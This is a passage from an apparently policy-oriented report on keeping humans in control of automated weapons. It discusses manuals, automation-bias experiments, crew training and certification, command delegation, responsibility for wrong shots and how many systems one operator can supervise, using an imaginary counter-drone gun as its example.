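Test findings can also arrive late. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, said in its fiscal 2014 report that the Navy had still not acted on earlier advice to finish testing and reporting on new versions of Aegis before ships deployed with them. More recently, DOT&E reported that the Navy expected to complete follow-on testing of some Aegis versions in fiscal 2027, and that a classified report would follow. Sailors with clearance can read a classified finding only if someone copies it into a document they use.

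Poor documentation can contribute to a system being judged unfit for service. In the mid-2000s DOT&E judged ships with one version of Aegis not operationally suitable. Its reasons included frequent rebooting, poor technical documentation and numerous workarounds that distracted operators.

The 2024 rules require Department of Defense testers to evaluate the instructions that users receive and how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Testers could do both by giving the manual to half of a group of operators, showing the whole group 40 recorded tracks and asking which ones the software will mislabel. If the operators who read the manual do no better than the others, the manual needs rewriting.

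### Two lessons from airliners

Even highly trained airline pilots can be surprised by a function they do not understand. Kahn and colleagues compare the two main manufacturers. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft dangerously, while Boeing warns the pilot but lets the pilot override the warning. Pilots who train on one type therefore learn whether they can override the aircraft's limits, as well as what each switch does.

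Boeing then added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to keep the aircraft stable and prevent conditions that could lead to a stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing did not communicate the change well. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and a third narrowly avoided crashing. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way when it rated the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crews of all three flights responded differently from what Boeing had assumed, and from one another.

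Clearer documentation might not have been enough, since Kahn and colleagues suspect that MCAS also departed from Boeing's own design principles. But a weapon manual should at least highlight any function that can act against the operator's inputs or that conflicts with a habit learned on an earlier version. Its writers should also watch crews deal with that function before assuming how they will respond.

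Air France Flight 447 shows why a manual has to cover what happens when automation stops. Ice on parts of the aircraft led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's responses stalled the aircraft. Automation had made stalls rare, and some people worried afterwards that it had also eroded pilots' skills. The gun's manual should list, for each fault, which functions stop, which continue and what the operator must do by hand. For example, if the transponder receiver fails, the software may keep labelling drones without its best evidence that some are friendly.

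### Describing a model that nobody can explain

When software follows fixed rules, its manual can list them. A Patriot crew that had read the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile might have realized that a returning jet could meet them. A manual can't do this for a learned model, which has no such list of rules. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation.

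The manual can still describe how such a model behaved in tests, but often not why, and that limits what a reader can infer. If the makers knew that the gun's software relied on the shape of a drone's rotors, a crew could expect trouble with any drone that had similar rotors. Without the reason, the crew knows only how the software handled the drones used in testing.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people already work safely with partners whose inner workings they don't understand. A military dog handler does not know how the dog's mind works but can often tell when the dog is about to misbehave. Similarly, Wood notes, owners may trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do. He concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency, and that people who work with opaque military AI should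 see themselves as its handlers rather than its users.

Handlers would start work long before a system reached the field. They would be present while developers trained it, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would judge whether conditions were safe enough to "take off the leash", and would halt a strike if they were not. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining the system. Wood expects this experience to give handlers reliable gut feelings, which are faster in combat than reading an explanation. He accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security.

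Wood discusses several limits to the comparison with dogs. A fault in networked software can spread across many weapons, whereas a frightened dog makes only one mistake. Soldiers may also grow too attached to their machines, and Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing a handler with a program that can move to a new machine, so that the hardware stays expendable.

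Wood also acknowledges that the analogy could backfire. People are fond of dogs, so thinking of a weapon as one may lead them to scrutinize it less and trust it more than they should. He leaves this question to long-term psychological research and presents his proposal as a sketch.

The evidence on complacency, which affects experts too, makes this worry serious. A handler's gut feelings improve with feedback, but software that is wrong once in a hundred times gives the handler few errors to learn from. Unlike a dog's character, a model's behaviour can also change overnight with an update, while the display looks the same.

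For manuals, the most useful part of the proposal is probably operators' early contact with the software. A few experienced operators who spent weeks trying to fool it would find ways to confuse it that no test plan had included. Because every gun runs the same software, their notes would be useful to every crew, unlike notes on one dog.

### Keeping the manual up to date

Each page of the manual should show the software version it describes, and the gun should display the version it is running. The crew compares the two at start-up. If the versions differ, the gun stays out of automatic mode.

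An update that reduces a system's total errors can still introduce new ones, which makes a crew's knowledge out of date. Suppose version 4.1 mislabels 50 of the 720 friendly test drones and version 4.2 mislabels 36, including 20 that 4.1 labelled correctly. Crews who have learned the old errors will not expect those 20. Testers can find the new errors by running both versions on the same recordings, and the change notice should list them.

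Crews then have to read the notice. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it changed their Autosteer software over the air and gave drivers an optional summary. Kahn and colleagues note that there was no training or certification, and videos from users suggest the instructions were easy to ignore. A force could keep automatic mode locked until each operator has answered a few questions about the change.

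Not every update deserves the same effort. A reasonable scheme for the gun might look like this:

| Change | Manual | Retraining | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix that leaves labels, display and timing as they were | New version number | None | None |
| A new screen layout or alarm | New pages | A short drill | None |
| A new firing threshold or a retrained classifier | New error rates and a list of new confusions | Practice on the new errors | Lawyers check that their earlier findings still hold |
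| A new target type, mode or operating environment | A new section, after testing | A full course | A new review |

Testers should decide which row applies, because retraining a model can alter labels that the developer never meant to change. The law gives limited help because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons but does not specify when an update makes an old weapon new. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that at a UN consultation in January 2026, a few participants wanted the draft on autonomous weapons to state that modifications to AI systems must lead to new training and technical support. A few also objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training.

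A manual can go out of date even if the system has not changed, for instance when an enemy starts flying a drone that was not in the model's training data. The 2024 Department of Defense rules require programme managers to set criteria for further testing after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly, in which case the crew will also need the earlier version of the manual. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks whether the programme and its vendor have budgeted for monitoring, retraining and updating the cards. If they have not, the manual may still describe the version that the vendor first delivered.

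Crews will find errors that testers missed, and other crews need to hear about them. The War Zone reports that nobody had properly passed the Gettysburg's equipment failures up the chain of command, and that the sailors on watch during the shootdown did not know their IFF was not working. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. If another ship had reported it earlier and the Navy had issued a notice, the Gettysburg's crew might have known to distrust a missing IFF reply.

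Crews should also report near misses. If they catch 80% of the software's wrong recommendations to fire, a force that investigates only wrong shots will see one in five of those errors. The gun's log can supply the version, mode and time, so the crew only needs to add what the object turned out to be. Crews also need to see that their reports lead to action. Air Force Times reports that Navy investigators linked unauthorised disclosures after the Gettysburg incident to aircrew who were upset that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat.

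### A specimen page

This page covers the imaginary gun. The warning comes first because a reader in a hurry may stop early. Naval Sea Systems Command also wanted warnings placed before the steps they apply to.

> **Counter-drone gun: modes and labels**
> This page covers software 4.2 and replaces the page for 4.1.
>
> **WARNING:** In automatic mode the gun fires unless you press STOP. In semiautomatic mode it fires only if you press FIRE.
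>
> 1. Check that the start-up screen shows 4.2. If not, stay in semiautomatic mode and tell the crew leader.
> 2. In tests, the software labelled these friendly drones hostile:
>    - clear weather, transponder working: 4 of 400 (1%)
>    - clear weather, transponder failed: 20 of 200 (10%)
>    - heavy rain, transponder working: 4 of 100 (4%)
>    - heavy rain, transponder failed: 8 of 20 (40%, from few flights)
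> 3. Unlike 4.1, software 4.2 sometimes labels large birds hostile when they fly straight at the gun.
> 4. "Hostile" means a score of 90 or more. Half the drones in the tests were hostile. Where most drones are friendly, a much larger share of these labels will be wrong.
> 5. If friendly replies vanish from every track at once (receiver fault) or one track splits in two (clutter or jamming), treat every label as "unknown" and call the crew leader.
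> 6. The system has not been tested in snow, with more than ten drones at once, or against decoys that copy a friendly reply.
> 7. The commander must use the gun only against small drones below 300 metres and within 3 kilometres. With 30 friendly flights a night and working transponders, expect a wrong label about one night in three in clear weather and about one a night in heavy rain. The gun cannot determine whether a drone has permission to fly, who is beneath it or whether a shot is worth the risk.
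> 8. Report every wrong label before the watch ends, including those you caught.

The 40% figure is rough, since 8 errors in 20 flights are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 64%. It still matters to the commander because heavy rain also blurs the camera picture that the crew uses to check the software's label. Rain therefore makes both the software and the check less reliable, which is a good reason to require a second observation post on wet nights.

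The page would also be useful to an enemy, especially the line about decoys, so the force may have to classify it. But a copy must stay at the console, where the crew can read it before the watch begins.

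## Training and certifying operators and commanders

A crew that has read in the manual that the software makes mistakes may still accept its next label. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams. The Political Declaration on military AI still calls for states to train people to reduce the risk of automation bias, and the American directive requires the services to certify their operators. Kahn thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to manage how people use AI, partly because they can train their users rigorously.

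Training could still reduce errors that it cannot eliminate. Anyone writing a training standard needs to know which kinds of practice reduce which errors, and how long the effect lasts.

### Practice with failures

Warning operators that an automated aid can fail does much less than letting them experience its failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A program raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they also had to log a reading every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random. The researchers warned all the students that the program could fail. For half of them, the program also missed two of the ten faults that occurred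 during practice.

The students then worked for 100 minutes. The program handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had already experienced missed alarms. When the program missed another fault later in the session, the rates were similar (22.2% and 18.2%), presumably because everyone had experienced a failure by then.

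Finally the program gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Practice with missed alarms had made no difference to this error. Bahner and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, students who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the program raised no alarm. A gun crew therefore needs practice with both friendly drones that the software labels hostile and hostile drones that it never flags.

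The groups were so small that 18.2% is two people out of 11. A larger experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), used 88 students and a similar simulator. The program gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

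Five of the eleven students who made the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the program was wrong, but four of those five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An instructor who only checked whether trainees opened the right displays would have passed all five.

Both experiments tested people within hours of the failure that was meant to teach them. In the 2010 experiment, trust fell sharply after the failure, then partly recovered as the program gave correct diagnoses. Neither experiment shows whether the lesson would last through six months of uneventful nights at an air base.

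### Courses about AI

A general course on AI may not protect people from a plausible wrong answer, though it costs less than simulator time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the training was to cover what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The experimenters planted serious errors in the advice available to half the physicians, who scored significantly lower than the others despite their training. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

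A little knowledge of AI might even make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification test. Participants learned a few features that distinguished their own country's aircraft from an adversary's, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answers.

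Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, their experience with coding and AI applications, and how much they had heard about AI. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

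The survey does not show that a half-day introduction to AI does harm by moving novices towards the peak. It compared different people, not the same people before and after a course. It also counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so some of the best-informed people may have been rejecting good advice. The score measured exposure more than understanding, since only 25 people out of about 9,000 got full marks on the quiz. Trainers may find it more useful that people who did better in the practice rounds switched less often. Skill at the task itself may give a person something to weigh against the advice.

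### The West Point comparison

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

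These percentages cover all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets made the error 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to the paper's statistical model, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the public's.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and suggests that whatever protects cadets from over-trust does not reduce algorithm aversion. The cadets' figure is hard to accept as a rejection rate because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round came with AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept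 the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

Defense One's headline on the study was Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), which claims more than the comparison can show. The cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the test | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
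| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. West Point also selects its students, and people who have chosen to become officers may take a test about enemy aircraft more seriously than people filling in an online survey. The statistical model adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, but not for unmeasured motives. AI background did not predict who made the error once the model adjusted for the other factors, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI explain the gap. The academy could test that idea by giving the lessons to a randomly chosen half of a year group and testing everyone before and after.

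Cadets were more willing than the public to act on what they heard about an adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when its testing was unfinished. This habit is sensible if the tests resemble the situation at hand, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. Instructors could build on the habit by teaching cadets to ask what conditions the tests covered.

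West Point says its AI teaching progresses from basic concepts to applied expertise, and that all cadets learn core skills in working with machines. Its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Most soldiers who will operate weapon consoles have not had this education. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

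### Hawley's case for expertise

Hawley blames Patriot's 2003 accidents partly on how the Army defined a trained crew. Before the war, he writes, training focused on certifying crews for the duty rotation, and a crew that completed its set drills counted as ready. He compares such crews to Patriot's software, which he calls brittle because it performs poorly in situations its designers did not anticipate. If the crew is brittle too, it will probably fail in the same unusual situations where the software needs correcting. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

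He wants crews to build expertise over a long period by working through "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. They would learn from experience when they can rely on the software and when they need to look more closely. Researchers call the result calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on the system more or less depending on how well it performs in each situation.

The Army improved its courses after 2003. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and instructors began teaching operators to query the system to confirm or reject its labels. But by Hawley's account, the Army mostly added these lessons to the old curriculum without making the courses much longer. He argues from decades of work on Patriot and from research on expertise, and offers no trial comparing two kinds of course.

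Drills are still useful because a crew in a hurry needs a fixed sequence of checks. But if every practice run ends in a shot, the crew learns to treat firing as the last step. Instructors should keep the sequence the same and vary what the checks show, so that some runs end without a shot.

### A course for the gun crew

For the imaginary gun, a course might run in this order:

| Stage | What the crew does | Why |
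|---|---|---|
| 1. By hand | Identifies drones through the camera and by calling air traffic control, with the software's labels hidden | The crew needs a judgement of its own before it meets the software's |
| 2. First sessions with the software | Meets wrong labels and unflagged drones on the first day | Crews form habits early |
| 3. Tough cases | Works out unfamiliar situations, such as a failed transponder in heavy rain or two faults at once | Real errors will not match the examples in the manual |
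| 4. Mode changes | Receives orders to change mode during a raid, and each time states what the gun will do if nobody acts | Mode confusion is most dangerous when the crew is busy |
| 5. Software off | Loses the labels halfway through a raid and carries on by hand | Crews that always have help may cope badly without it |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to show trainees the system's failures early, though many courses would wait until trainees have learned how it normally works. The report cites research in which people's early experience with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. If the gun's operator can accept a label with one button but has to fill in a form to reject it, the course will teach the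 operator to accept labels, whatever the instructor says.

Two studies support the stages without the software. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that people had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated of the aids tested. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better than their classmates while they had it. In an exam without it, they did 17% worse than classmates who had never used it. Their teachers could not have seen this problem from the practice results. Although identifying drones is different from passing an exam, a unit that only tests its crews with the software on could miss a similar weakness.

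None of the experiments above shows how often crews need refresher training, because none retested people months later. A service could find out by testing some crews one month after the course, others after three and others after six. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews catch 85% of wrong labels after one month, 80% after three and 60% after six. If the standard is 80%, they need a refresher every three months. They should have it sooner if a software update changes which drones the gun confuses.

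### Commanders and legal advisers

A commander needs to practise deciding whether to allow automatic mode, where and for how long, but does not need to be good at recognising drones. An instructor could hand the commander a flight schedule, a weather forecast, a threat report and the manual page on the software's errors, then ask for an order. One of the documents would contain a problem, such as snow in the forecast when nobody has tested the gun in snow, or an inspection flight due ten minutes before automatic mode expires. The simulator would then play out the night under the commander's order.

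Commanders should also spend an hour at the console. A commander who has tried to check three drones in 83 seconds is less likely to sign a rule that requires an operator to "supervise the system at all times".

They also need practice in working out, from their own base's traffic figures, what share of the software's hostile labels will be wrong.

Legal advisers need to practise finding out what a recommendation is based on. An instructor could give an adviser on a targeting staff a file like the one for the school listed as a depot, in which several documents repeat one old mistake. The adviser passes by tracing the documents to the same record and sending the file back. For the gun, advisers could practise putting its settings back into words and comparing them with the rules of engagement.

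### Rotation, cost and realism

Armed forces move people between jobs every few years or sooner, and Hawley says that Patriot operators leave their consoles before they become truly proficient. If operators need nine months in the job to become reliable and move on after 18, about half of them are still learning at any time. Keeping them for 36 months would cut that to a quarter and halve the number of new operators to train each year. But operators who stay may miss promotions that depend on broad experience, so the personnel office would have to make long postings worthwhile for them.

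Simulator time costs money and takes crews off duty. Testing a crew on 100 recommendations at two minutes each takes more than three hours, not counting teaching. A small force could save simulator time by replaying recordings of its own traffic on ordinary computers for identification practice, and keeping the full simulator for mode changes and raids.

Realism is a harder problem. Operators matter most in extreme situations, which Hawley notes are the hardest to train for in a simulator. Scenario writers can include only what they can imagine. Near misses reported by other crews would widen the range, as would cases invented by experienced operators assigned to fool the software. A simulator also cannot reproduce the fear that the next drone may be carrying a bomb, which is a reason to treat its results as somewhat optimistic.

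### Certifying a crew

Certification has to include errors that examiners have planted, because attendance certificates and questionnaires don't show what a crew will do with a wrong label. Slides from a 2021 presentation published by the National Academies distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is behaviour, and report that the correlation between them is often low. An operator may say that the software needs watching and still accept its output every time.

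Suppose a crew in a simulator receives 100 recommendations to fire, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. It accepts 76 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so it scores 84%. A crew that accepted every recommendation would score 80%, and this crew still followed 12 of the 20 wrong ones, or 60%.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Overall score | Errors followed | Right advice rejected |
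|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Trusting crew | 76 | 12 | 84% | 60% | 5% |
| Cautious crew | 68 | 4 | 84% | 20% | 15% |

The two crews have the same overall score, but the trusting crew would shoot at three times as many friendly drones as the cautious crew, which would let through three times as many hostile ones. Examiners must report both error rates, and the service must set a pass mark for each. A base with heavy friendly traffic and few attacks might let crews reject good advice more often than a base under constant attack would.

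The overall score becomes even more misleading when errors are rare. If only two of the 100 recommendations were wrong, the trusting crew would score about 94% with the same habits, while the crew that accepts everything without checking would score 98%. An examiner who ranked crews by overall score would put the second crew at the top.

Crews also follow errors for different reasons. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists' use of AI, describes a 2012 review's method for isolating automation bias, which is to count the cases in which a person abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong output. The gun's drill makes this easy because the crew leader identifies the drone before hearing the label. Suppose the leader of the trusting crew was right at first about 15 of the 20 wrongly labelled drones, and the crew followed 12 of the wrong labels. In five of those cases the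 leader had already misidentified the drone, and more practice with the camera should help. In the other seven, or 47% of the 15, the crew gave up a correct judgement because of the label. That crew needs more practice at holding to its evidence when the label contradicts it.

The test should include hostile drones that the software fails to flag, with a separate score for how many the crew notices. Bahner and colleagues found that students who missed a silent failure were no more likely than others to follow a wrong diagnosis, so a good result on one kind of error does not guarantee a good result on the other.

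A handful of planted errors is too few to test a crew reliably. If the pass mark is 80%, a crew that catches only 60% of errors has about a one-in-three chance of passing a test with five planted errors, but only about a one-in-20 chance with 20. A crew that catches 90% would pass the 20-error test about 96% of the time.

If examiners plant 20 errors in one afternoon, the crew soon realises that the software is unusually bad that day and starts checking everything. Examiners could instead plant one error in each of 20 routine simulator sessions over several months, without announcing which sessions count. The results would be closer to how the crew performs on an ordinary night. Examiners should plant errors only in the simulator, given Bainbridge's warning about lost trust.

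Someone outside the unit should choose the errors in the test and mark it. A unit short of crews has a strong incentive to pass everyone, and if it knows the errors in advance, it can drill the answers. The certificate should name the two people who took the test together, the software version and the test conditions. If the crew leader moves to another post, the operator's result with the old leader is weak evidence of how the new pair will handle a disagreement.

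The commander should see the crew's scores as well as whether it passed. A commander who knows that tonight's crew follows one wrong label in five, and that the software produces about one wrong label on a rainy night, can expect a wrong shot on roughly one rainy night in five unless something else prevents it. The commander can then keep the inspection drones on the ground until morning.

Examiners can test a targeting staff in the same way, by mixing files with known errors into a batch of genuine ones and recording which desk catches each error. They must do this on a training copy of the system, because if a planted file reached the live target list, everyone further down the chain would see it as a target the staff had approved.

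## Delegation, responsibility and span of control in command concepts

A crew's test scores protect people only if the person who chooses the gun's mode acts on them. A command concept is a document, usually part of doctrine or a standing order, that sets out which level of command makes which decisions about a weapon. For an automatic mode, it specifies who may authorise its use and for how long, who may withdraw that authorisation, and what the crew must report to its superiors.

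### Authorising and withdrawing a mode

The authority to switch a counter-drone gun to automatic mode should sit at the lowest level of command that can see all the friendly traffic near the gun. The gun's crew leader could make the switch fastest but may not know which flights are due. A regional headquarters knows about the flights but might answer after the raid is over. The base defence commander is a reasonable compromise. The concept should also name a deputy, so that the decision does not fall to whoever is at the console while the commander is asleep.

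| Decision about the gun | Who may take it | What goes upward |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise automatic mode for 20 minutes | The base defence commander or the deputy | The reason and the expiry time, at once |
| Renew it | The same two people, after a fresh look at the flight schedule | The number of renewals that night |
| Withdraw it | Anyone on the crew, air traffic control or any superior | Who withdrew it and why, after the raid |
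| Restore it | The commander or the deputy | The answer to whatever worried the person who withdrew it |

Withdrawing automatic mode is deliberately easier than authorising it. The crew can still fire by hand if someone wrongly takes the gun out of automatic mode, though they may not keep up with a large raid. But if someone wrongly leaves it in that mode, the first sign of the mistake may be a shot at a friendly drone. The commander has to be reachable within a minute or so to reauthorise automatic mode, or one nervous decision to withdraw it could weaken the defence for the rest of the raid.

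The gun's log can supply most of these reports, which spares the crew a distraction. Headquarters needs them because nobody at a single base can see the combined effect. If five neighbouring bases all switch their guns to automatic mode, each for a good reason, a friendly drone with a failed transponder may have no safe way home.

### Mission command

Many Western armies teach mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, then leaves them to decide how. It works because a lieutenant who knows the purpose of an order can depart from the plan when the plan no longer serves that purpose.

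Suppose the commander's purpose is to keep the base hospital running. While the gun is in automatic mode, a neighbouring unit sends a small drone carrying blood for the hospital. Nobody has listed the flight, and the drone sends no reply identifying it as friendly. A lieutenant who had heard about the delivery would hold fire without asking anyone. The gun follows its settings and shoots the drone down, which defeats the commander's purpose.

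The commander can therefore delegate to the gun only by setting limits, but can still delegate to the people around it by stating an intent. The order authorising automatic mode should state its purpose in one sentence, and the crew leader should be free to return to semiautomatic mode whenever the settings conflict with that purpose. Mission command normally lets subordinates take extra risks to achieve the commander's aim, but they should not be free to loosen the gun's tested settings.

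Mission command also depends on trust that carries over between situations. A commander who has seen a lieutenant cope with several surprises has some reason to expect good sense in the next one. A good test record for software gives much less reassurance about how it will behave outside the test conditions. Although software built on a language model may restate an order's purpose fluently, a commander should ask how it behaved in tests where following the order's wording would have defeated that purpose.

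### Who answers for a wrong shot

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, blaming this person protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and ordered it. On Hawley's account, the tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown may be an example.

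Some people can have far more power over an outcome than others. Suppose, for example, that 30 friendly drones fly past the gun at even intervals over a ten-hour night, and the software labels 1% of them hostile.

| Arrangement | Expected wrong shots per night |
|---|---|
| Automatic mode all night, nobody intervenes | 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 |
| Automatic mode all night, operator stops half the wrong shots | 0.15 |
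| Automatic mode for 20 minutes, nobody intervenes | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The operator can halve the risk by working hard all night, but the commander can cut it to a thirtieth by authorizing automatic fire for a shorter period. This comparison ignores any errors made while the crew is firing by hand. An inquiry that starts with the operator's last ten seconds will miss the commander's decision about how long to allow automatic fire, which affected the risk most.

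A command concept can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong:

| Who | What they answer for | Written evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and programme office | Disclosing known errors; a clear display; a stop control that works in time | A signed list of the software's errors and unsuitable uses |
| Officials who approve the weapon | The operating limits, and the claim that crews can catch errors | Test reports |
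| Commander who authorises the mode | The place, the time, the traffic and the choice of crew | The order, with its reasons |
| Crew | Following the drill, stopping when a listed event occurs, reporting errors | The gun's log |

The first row is usually the weakest, because crews rarely see what a manufacturer promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress require a model card before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list a system's known failures and the uses for which it is not certified. An investigator could then tell whether a commander had ignored the card or the card was wrong.

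Sharing responsibility so widely could leave nobody answerable. The table reduces that danger by making each person responsible for a decision they made. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake as a U.S. Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one direction. He authorised his men to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos was not a crumple zone, because he had weighed the evidence and could have withheld the order. An operator with ten seconds to act and a display that shows the wrong mode is in a very different position.

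### Overriding, refusing and pressure for speed

An operator who stops the gun takes a personal risk, because everyone will see any drone that gets through but may never learn that the software was about to make a mistake. The command concept should therefore promise that crew members who stop an engagement and give an honest reason will not be punished for the result. Reviews should still cover every stop, and a crew that repeatedly stops correct engagements needs more training or reassignment.

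Refusing an order is harder to protect, because soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but an order to use automatic mode when the software version doesn't match the manual may only be unwise. The operator could state the problem and ask the commander to repeat the order by name, and the log would record both statements. The commander could still insist, but having to do so on the record gives a hurried officer a reason to check the version number.

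Senior leaders can also put pressure on crews. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth favours "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replied that a sole focus on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. A crew that hears such remarks may conclude that its superiors will forgive a wrong shot more readily than a failure to fire, whatever the written rules require.

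A command concept can require anyone who shortens a check or raises a cap on targets to sign the change and record the reason, so that crews don't skip steps on their own in response to a defense secretary's general calls for speed.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of systems that one person can manage, called fan-out, with a simple formula:

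fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention. Suppose a drone can search by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's time. While it searches, the operator can deal with nine others:

9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones

If each decision takes three minutes, because the operator has to check a possible target against other evidence, the answer falls sharply:

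9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 drones

A force of 100 drones then needs 25 operators instead of ten. This gives planners a reason to prefer short decisions, and the formula doesn't account for the quality of those decisions. It gives a fan-out of 28 for an operator who approves each target in 20 seconds without checking it. Planners should base the interaction time on crews who catch enough of the software's errors to pass certification.

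The formula also assumes that the drones need attention at regular, evenly spaced times, that switching between them takes no time, and that the operator has no other work. At a fan-out of ten, the operator is busy every minute of the watch. If the drones ask for attention at random instead, each in one minute out of ten, two or more will ask in the same minute about a quarter of the time:

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.26

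In combat, an enemy column, a burst of jamming or a rainstorm can trigger requests from every drone at once, so requests don't arrive at random. If ten arrive together and each takes the operator a minute, the last waits nine minutes. If the targets will be gone in two minutes, the operator can start on only three requests in that time.

| Nine minutes of neglect time | One-minute decisions | Three-minute decisions |
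|---|---|---|
| Formula as it stands | 10 | 4 |
| Half a minute to switch between drones | 7 | 3 |
| All ask at once, and none can wait more than two minutes | 3 | 1 |

The bottom row is the safer basis for a command concept if every request matters. A force without enough operators for that has to decide what a drone does when nobody answers its request. The drone could keep circling, return home or attack, but only attacking could lead to a wrong strike because no operator was available.

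Commanders also have a fan-out, a limit on how many systems one person can manage. If permission for automatic mode lasts 20 minutes and a proper renewal takes five of them, a commander doing nothing else can manage four guns (15 ÷ 5 + 1). A commander responsible for eight will start renewing permissions without reviewing them.

### Approval of each engagement

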